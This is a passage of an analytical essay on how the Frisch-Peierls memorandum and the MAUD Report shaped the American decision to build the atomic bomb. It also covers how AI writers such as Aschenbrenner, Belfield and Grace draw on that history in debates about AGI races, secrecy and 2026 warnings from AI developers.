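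The error did matter for the cost, because a bomb with 77 times as much U-235 needs 77 times as much separation work. Frisch and Peierls thought that separating enough uranium would take only "several months" in the best case. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the government that the critical size was the only uncertainty in their conclusions, and that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build. They asked for immediate steps to separate a small amount of U-235, which would settle the point. They were still "fairly confident" of roughly a pound, which was far too confident. British and American physicists soon realised that the figure was probably much too low, so neither government committed itself to a large programme based on it.

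### The case for having a bomb

Frisch and Peierls wrote two papers, a seven-page technical one and a three-page summary for non-physicists. In the summary they discussed strategy at some length, though they said they did not feel competent to do so. They expected the bomb to produce an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city, and radioactive material that might kill people several miles downwind.

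Frisch and Peierls admitted they had no information about a German project. But all the theoretical data were in print, so it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. They suggested watching the uranium mines under German control, any German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes. They also thought that perhaps no German had yet connected isotope separation with a bomb and that a rumour might give one the idea, so they asked the government to keep their paper secret.

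Frisch and Peierls thought that if Germany got the bomb, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take months, so they wanted Britain to start production as soon as possible rather than wait for proof that Germany had a bomb, even if Britain never meant to attack with its own. They doubted that Britain should attack with it, because the wind would spread the radioactivity. Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, and they wrote that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They considered exploding it under water near a naval base, but thought this too would kill many civilians.

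Einstein had offered Roosevelt a few clues about German intentions. Frisch and Peierls did not need any, because their argument rested on the lack of a defence and the time it would take to catch up. That makes their argument stronger in one way, but it would have justified a bomb programme against any capable enemy, whatever that enemy was doing. It also depended partly on their mistake about how much uranium a bomb needed, which led them to think that a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the industrial effort the United States needed as larger than any before it, and separating isotopes took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. A plant on that scale would have been very hard to hide from Allied aircraft.

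### The MAUD Committee

Oliphant passed the papers to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the scientific study of air warfare. Tizard asked George Thomson, a physicist who had begun uranium experiments after reading the French papers of 1939, to assemble a group to investigate. The group first met on 10 April 1940 and soon took the code name MAUD. Its members included James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not sit on the committee their memorandum had prompted, but Thomson arranged for them to advise it.

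The committee spent fifteen months on experiments and calculations and consulted industrial firms about building a plant. In its July 1941 report, the MAUD Committee (1941) recalled that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now concluded that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of U-235 would make a bomb as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. The Cambridge physicist G. I. Taylor had supplied the blast calculation behind this figure, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*. To show officials the scale, the committee described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which had destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile.

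The committee proposed to separate the isotopes by turning the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and passing it through a long series of very fine gauzes. The lighter molecules, which contain U-235, get through slightly more easily. A plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries estimated that it could deliver the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943. The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because anything below the critical mass would not explode, but it thought the evidence good enough to proceed. It asked for "the highest priority" and for closer work with the United States, and left open where to build the plant.

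The committee knew slightly more about Germany's efforts than Frisch and Peierls had. It knew that the Germans had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, which it now thought of little use for a bomb, and it noted that its own approach would occur to "any capable physicist". But its case for the bomb no longer depended on Germany. The committee expected the bomb to be decisive in the war, and thought the work worthwhile even if the war ended first, since no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. Its conclusions did not repeat Frisch and Peierls's doubt about whether Britain should use one.

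### How the report reached Roosevelt

Americans had been in touch with the committee since autumn 1940, but most of their own effort still went into reactors. In the usual account, the British sent their report to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant flew over in August 1941 to find out why nobody had replied, discovered what had happened, and took the findings directly to Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Ord gives this account, as does Wellerstein in his interview with Grace. Wellerstein adds that the British emissary won over Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American defence research.

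But Bush already knew about the report. A few days after 11 July, the London liaison office of his research committee, the NDRC, sent a draft to him and his close collaborator James Conant, the president of Harvard, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Smyth likewise records that both men had the first draft that summer, and that Thomson gave Conant the official version on 3 October. Although Briggs withheld the findings from the physicists on his committee, they still reached Bush, who could act on them.

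Oliphant probably made more difference to the physicists. Byers writes that when Oliphant visited Fermi in 1941, he found him uninterested in bombs and concerned only with whether a reactor would work. Lawrence was far more receptive. In September, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, discussed the matter with Conant during the university's anniversary celebrations, and the three agreed that the programme needed more effort. The Nuclear Museum quotes Conant as saying that month that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got".

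Compton was by then chairing a series of reviews for the National Academy of Sciences. Briggs deserves some credit for these, since he had asked for an impartial review in the spring. After the first report, on 17 May, the NDRC approved $267,000. Bush wanted more on the engineering, but the second report, on 11 July, disappointed him. American opinion at this stage, in Wellerstein's summary, was that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort during the war.

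For the third review, Bush told Compton to cover critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British results. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported on 6 November that a U-235 bomb of "superlatively destructive power" was as sure as any untested prediction could be. With every possible effort, the country might have significant numbers of these bombs within three or four years. The committee put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms, because nobody had yet separated enough U-235 to measure how it responds to fast neutrons. It called for "urgent development" and suggested reorganising the whole programme.

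| | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-235 needed | about a pound | about 11 kg | 2–100 kg | critical mass of 46 kg for a bare sphere |
| Explosive effect, in TNT | about 1,000 tons (of dynamite) | 1,800 tons | about 30 tons per kg of U-235 | about 15,000 tons at Hiroshima |
| Cost of separation plant | "not prohibitive" | £5 million (about $20 million) | $50–100 million | about $500 million for gaseous diffusion alone |
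| First bombs | several months to separate the uranium, at best | end of 1943 | three or four years | July–August 1945 |

The Americans estimated the date and cost more accurately than the British did, but the damage less accurately. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) adds that the MAUD Committee also had a pessimistic figure for the critical mass, which was close to the true value.

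The American report by Compton's committee was partly a check on the British MAUD Report, although the committee also did a good deal of its own work. It used a secret British paper to estimate how much of the uranium would split before the bomb blew itself apart. It also knew that Taylor rated the destructive effect of the blast much more highly than it did, although it had not seen his calculation. Smyth is therefore only partly right to treat the two reports as independent evaluations on the grounds that the committee never saw the MAUD Report.

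Roosevelt did not wait for Compton's report. On 9 October, four weeks before Compton submitted it, Bush described the British findings to the president and Vice President Henry Wallace, and stressed how uncertain the predictions were. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* says Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development, but to get permission before going into production. Roosevelt also promised to find the money and asked Bush to draft a letter opening the subject with the British government at the highest level. Only Roosevelt, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff would now decide policy.

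Bush sent Roosevelt the Academy's report on 27 November and announced the reorganisation just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. He put Compton, Lawrence and Harold Urey, a Columbia chemist, in charge of the main lines of research. On 16 December a meeting Wallace had called endorsed the arrangements. Two days later Lawrence received $400,000 for his magnetic method of separating isotopes. All sixteen uranium projects the government had approved up to November came to about $300,000. Roosevelt returned the Academy's report on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten note that began "V. B. OK".

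### Which warning led to the bomb

Popular accounts usually start with Einstein. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, for example, says that Einstein's letter "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project". The short official history on Atomic Archive makes a similar but more careful claim, calling Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 the first of many decisions that led to the bomb.

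Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee because Sachs and Einstein approached him, and it gave physicists a place to bring their results. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, findings from half a dozen American laboratories suggested by March 1940 that concentrated U-235 could produce an enormous explosion, though proving it would take a great deal of money and organisation. Once physicists had stopped publishing on fission, they could exchange results only through Briggs's committee. When Bush took charge of defence research in June 1940, he inherited a programme that already had members, plans and a request for $140,000.

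Byers also points to the reactor, since the first government money went to Fermi and Szilard's graphite and uranium system, and a later version of it made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Wellerstein, who is sceptical about the letter, grants that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have moved to other war work.

The sceptics have the better evidence on what changed in 1941. Katja Grace examined the episode in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New report* summarises her finding that the letter led to the Uranium Committee, but that the committee "does not appear to have caused the later acceleration" of American work. Spending figures support this conclusion. By November 1941 the NDRC had approved several million dollars for radar research at a single laboratory, more than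 ten times the total for uranium. Ord calculates that the United States spent over a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the effort as in the first three. He also writes that the country was stuck with a badly run committee for three years, but only 26 months passed between its first meeting and the reorganisation of December 1941.

In the interview with Grace, Wellerstein goes further than her study and doubts that the bomb would have come any later if Einstein had never written. The Navy's research laboratory was already interested in fission, so he thinks a similar committee would have appeared somewhere in the government, at the latest when Bush founded the NDRC. He admits that this is speculation and that his reading is stronger than most historians'. His claim about the committee seems plausible, because the actual committee did so little in its first year that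 a replacement starting in mid-1940 would not have been far behind.

How much the British report changed depends on what the Americans had worked out without it, and accounts of that conflict. Ord writes that the American programme did not consider a U-235 bomb using fast neutrons until the British explained it. According to the Academy's history, American scientists expected early in 1940 that concentrated U-235 would produce a huge explosion. They probably had the general idea but no convincing estimate of how little uranium a bomb would need, and no plan for getting it. American opinion was already changing by the summer of 1941, when Compton and Lawrence asked for the third review. Smyth gives their reasons as new American measurements of U-235 and growing confidence in isotope separation, and mentions the British optimism as a further reason for Bush and Conant.

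The Americans had found a second route to a bomb, which the British had decided not to follow. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson had published the first step in June 1940. Early in 1941 a Berkeley group under the chemist Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium and showed that slow neutrons split it. Seaborg later chronicled this work in *Early History of Heavy Isotope Research at Berkeley*. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two without the difficulty of separating isotopes. John Cockcroft had suggested looking into plutonium in a letter of December 1940, which reached Lawrence, but the British had few people to spare and kept them on U-235. The MAUD Committee therefore contributed little to the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki except the general conviction that bombs were possible.

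The strongest case that the letter mattered rests on the reactor, which was needed to make plutonium. But the Hiroshima bomb used separated uranium and needed no reactor, and Ord notes that the project finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other. If the letter had never been written and Fermi's reactor had come a few months later, the United States would probably still have had a uranium bomb in the summer of 1945.

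The MAUD Report probably influenced the American decision more directly, because Bush took its findings to Roosevelt and won his approval before Bush's own reviewers had finished. Without it, the Academy's third review and Pearl Harbor might well have led to the same decision by the spring of 1942. Even that short delay could have mattered, because the first bomb was ready only a month before Japan surrendered.

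## How writers on AI use the episode

Writers on AI have drawn nearly opposite lessons from these events. Some admire a few people who acted early while officials delayed, while others see frightened scientists who rushed a terrible weapon into the world.

### Aschenbrenner's case for acting early

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he used the early history of the bomb to predict how the US government would react. Szilard saw that a bomb was possible before others did, while his colleagues thought it proper to play down the possibility. Experimental results convinced them, and once most scientists believed a bomb was close,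 the government launched the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner expected AI to follow the same course. Each jump in capability would convince more people, and some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner does not expect officials to do this gracefully. He cites the $6,000 that Fermi waited months for, and Szilard's belief that slow officials delayed the work by at least a year. He does not necessarily expect nationalisation either. He thinks the leading laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department as Boeing does, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it, because he thinks startups cannot keep Chinese spies out and no chief executive should command what would be a decisive weapon.

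Aschenbrenner feared that spies would copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished AI system, or learn how laboratories train one. He conceded that strict security might slow a laboratory by 10% and hurt it against its competitors, but argued that the country would gain if all of them accepted it. Joliot's group faced much the same problem in 1939, when they feared that rivals would publish first. Aschenbrenner's own precedent comes from 1940. He writes that secrecy came "just in time", and that Fermi's unpublished graphite result left the Germans on a wrong path that "ultimately doomed" their effort.

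That claim is too strong. Bothe's figure for carbon was wrong because his graphite contained boron, but the German army knew about the boron by early 1942 and still rejected graphite as too hard to purify. It also had other reasons for giving up on a large effort. When American physicists began censoring themselves in June 1940, the army's project was nine months old and the basic facts about fission had already been published. Soviet espionage would have been a better precedent. Ord calls the spying on the American and British programmes a dramatic success, and the spies succeeded against a government project under military secrecy. This supports Aschenbrenner's fear of espionage but weakens his argument that a government project is the way to stop it.

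Aschenbrenner also misjudges how the government came to support the work. Roosevelt approved it in October 1941 on the strength of the British findings, without waiting for American experts to agree. Aschenbrenner dates the British conclusion to March 1941, four months before the MAUD Report, and this makes the Americans look slower than they were. If AI followed the same course, one credible technical report that reached the right officials could start a government project well before the experts agreed.

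Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a list by Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker* of Aschenbrenner's other forecasts that have come true: spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, software firms are struggling, and AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Aschenbrenner has started an investment fund based on his view of AI. The fund lost about $35 billion in July 2026 but was still well up on the year.

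The government project had not appeared by early December 2026, although officials had invoked the Manhattan Project by name. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But Gibbons writes that company heads still make the decisions about releasing models. In November, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) was still urging the government to nationalise the companies.

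So far the government has behaved more like a regulator. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away, so it is too early to call this forecast wrong.

### Belfield and the mistaken race

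Haydn Belfield, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had already used the same history to warn against such a project. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022) he argued that the Allied scientists believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany decided against a large bomb project in 1942. He concluded that their work mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade, because the United States would have found the cost hard to justify in peacetime. He speculated that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, governments would have had a better chance of agreeing to control it.

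He pairs this with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the defence research institute RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on the danger. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles.

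Belfield feared that people who worry about AI would one day make the same mistake and press for an American sprint to AGI because they thought China might get there first. He measured a sprint by the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost, 0.4% of American GDP, which was equivalent to about $84 billion in 2022. Ord puts the peak at only a two-thousandth of GDP, but the project cost $2 billion in an economy of roughly $220 billion a year, so its peak must have been closer to Belfield's figure. If Witt is right about infrastructure spending, AI companies have since spent many times $84 billion without any national project.

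Belfield draws three lessons:

- Before backing a sprint, make sure that a rival is really sprinting. One can look for leading researchers who stop publishing, track where computing power is, and follow government spending.
- Be careful about secrecy, because officials can use it to hide the fact that there is no race and to sideline people who doubt it.
- Scientists should not give up their power easily, since a sprint needs both their advocacy and their labour.

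Intelligence on Germany would not have settled much when Roosevelt gave his approval in October 1941, because the German army did not decide to cut back until December. Good intelligence could have mattered more in 1942. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace that Bush made his final push for bomb production late that year, expecting it to cost $400 million. Even then, the MAUD Committee's case for a bomb did not depend on a German rival.

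Belfield also credits the letter with too much. In his timeline it "advocates for setting up a Manhattan Project", which Einstein did not do.

Belfield illustrates the effects of secrecy with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. In the autumn of 1944 a British associate told Rotblat that there was no German programme to deter, and he promptly resigned, the only scientist to do so. He kept his reasons to himself under threat of deportation. One reader replied that Rotblat's colleagues had the same information and stayed, which suggests that people find it hard to leave a project once they have invested in it. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

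An AI researcher determined to "not repeat the nuclear weapons story" writes in Scientific American that the German bomb effort stopped in 1944. The Allies learned this at around the same time. Los Alamos opened in 1943, so its scientists were never racing a large German effort.

Belfield grants that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", given what they knew at the time. One commenter thought he was still judging with hindsight, because nobody could have been sure of Hitler's intentions and the scientists had to weigh what would happen if his regime got the bomb first. Belfield replied that their actions up to 1942 were defensible, but that accurate information would have been useful in 1942–43. He found it striking how little changed once they had that information in 1944.

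Another commenter objected that Belfield had built his lessons on two cases in which people overestimated a rival, and had mentioned the opposite error only in passing. American officials, for example, had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb, and it took four years. Belfield accepted the criticism. He had not tried to find out which error is more common, but wanted to give people such as machine-learning researchers a story to remember when somebody told them they were in a race. Two cases are enough for that purpose, but they don't show how often such a race turns out to be imaginary.

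A third reader doubted that the scientists had given up their power, because they had used it very effectively for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that scientists should not become advocates merely because a race seems inevitable, and that they can leave if the race turns out not to exist. This advice would have been more useful in 1939 than later. Officials dropped the émigrés from the Uranium Committee in June 1940, and from October 1941 Roosevelt restricted policy decisions to six people. In July 1945, Szilard and some 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman about the use of the bomb, but James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching him.

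### Grace on prediction and secrecy

Katja Grace's 2015 study for MIRI examined whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk, as people had claimed, and whether his case held lessons for AI.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looks for past efforts that resemble AI safety work. Such work tries to solve an unfamiliar problem perhaps fifteen years or more in advance, with little feedback on whether it is helping and while most respected scientists are unconcerned. Critics had suggested that few successful efforts had these features, but the researchers reasoned that this justifies pessimism only if people have often tried and failed. They judged Szilard's secret patent of 1934 a "reasonably good example", although he filed it only eleven years before the first bomb, and the letter to Roosevelt came only six years before.

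Grace credited Szilard with several correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that bombs based on it could be critical in the conflict with Germany. She found that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later secrecy campaign was more successful, because he persuaded physicists to withhold many sensitive results. She concluded that he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. But this may have made little difference, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

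Her conclusion about secrecy seems right, and it is much more cautious than Aschenbrenner's. Szilard's predictions deserve a little less credit, because he was right about the consequences but mostly wrong about the mechanism. According to Wellerstein, the 1934 patent relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons, and some of the reactions in it would have released no energy.

People who warn about AI without knowing exactly how it might go wrong could take some comfort from this. But Wellerstein wonders whether a visionary is just "a crank who later turns out to be correct". Szilard is famous because fission turned out to exist. A fair test of early warnings must include people who were equally confident about dangers that never materialized, and nobody has listed them.

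Szilard is also an awkward model because he tried both to slow the technology in Germany, by keeping results secret, and to speed it up in America, by writing to Roosevelt. Belfield's criticism applies only to the second effort.

### The letter in the arguments of 2026

Writers on both sides of the American debate about racing China in AI now use the letter. In *Protecting America's Future*, Kadish (2026) asks readers to imagine that Einstein had warned Roosevelt about the bomb but told him not to build it, and that the Nazis had built it instead. Kadish, a governor of the Gatestone Institute, a conservative think tank, concludes that there can be "no pause in America's pursuit of AI dominance".

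The history does not support Kadish. The German army gave up on a large effort because of its own shortages and deadlines, which American restraint would not have changed. The bomb also did not assure victory over Germany, which surrendered ten weeks before the first test. Kadish would have a stronger case if he used Frisch and Peierls's argument that a country cannot wait for proof of an enemy's weapon if it has no defence against it. He would then have to show that AI resembles the bomb in that respect, which he doesn't attempt.

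An essayist in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, blames the AI race on fear of falling behind China. The essayist asks what there would be to win and calls it "historically ignorant" to take the Manhattan Project as a model.

Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, focuses more on the scientists' position. A professor of ethics and finance at New York University, he writes that Einstein and Szilard urged Roosevelt to develop nuclear weapons and that their letter "precipitated the launch of the Manhattan Project". Both claims are overstated, since Einstein asked for much less and the British report did more to speed up the work. Posner also writes that the project's scientists saw the dangers almost from the start but lacked the power to impose limits, and he sees the same alarm among AI engineers today. He is right that the scientists had little say over the bomb.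 But some of the people now raising alarms about AI run the companies that build it, and they have far more control over it than Szilard had over the uranium work.

In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) asks why such people keep building. He went through Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. He thinks it extremely likely that somebody will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if it is feasible. The war gives some reason to be less confident. As Belfield told one of his readers, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all knew about fission, but none of them made an all-out wartime effort of its own. They thought a bomb would cost too much and probably come too late.

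### Two warnings from AI developers

AI developers issued two warnings in 2026 that can be compared with Einstein's 1939 letter. The comparison is this report's own, as neither group mentions the letter in its statement.

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and more soon joined. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter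 Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the acceleration he fears to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

The December warning concerned weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings had rattled markets in the week leading up to the statement.

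| | Einstein and Szilard, August 1939 | AI company employees, July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | refugee physicists with no official position | more than 1,100 staff, including some company leaders | the companies that made the discovery |
| Evidence about a rival | a halt in Czech uranium sales; uranium research in Berlin | none about a particular rival; competitive pressure on every company and country | none specific; a reminder that other countries also have AI laboratories |
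| Request | an official contact, uranium ore, help with raising money | support for international tools to pace automated AI research | a faster move to new encryption standards |
| Own stake | Szilard wanted money for experiments and had patented the chain reaction; Einstein had no obvious stake | their employers would have to slow down, but so would competitors | both sell AI models and want to continue this research |

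The July statement resembles the telegram that Szilard and his friends sent to Paris in March 1939 more than it resembles the letter to Roosevelt. The signatories mention rivals to explain why nobody can slow down alone, whereas Einstein mentioned one as a reason to hurry. The telegram was also an attempt to get competitors in several countries to hold back together. Joliot refused partly because he doubted that everyone would comply, and Szilard had no way of reassuring him. The AI employees want the government to support tools meant to provide that kind of reassurance.

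December's closest precedent is the withholding of results at Columbia. The groups in Paris and New York found secondary neutrons within weeks of each other, so silence in one laboratory could not protect the secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI also reached their findings separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could do the same. But the companies have a remedy, whereas Frisch and Peierls knew of none for the bomb. The companies can use the time they gain to move their own systems to the new encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses. Both plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

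ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the companies gain by warning about their own products. A coordinated slowdown could help the leading companies stay ahead, though it would also cost them sales. In December the two companies argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may well be true, but it also suits companies that want to carry on. In the 1930s, British physicists suspected Szilard of wanting money, but he was right about the chain reaction.

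If the people giving a warning have a commercial motive, that is a better reason to check the warning than to dismiss it. Bush had the National Academy of Sciences review the British figures in 1941. Outside cryptographers cannot yet check the December findings because the companies have not published their methods, but the government could arrange a review.
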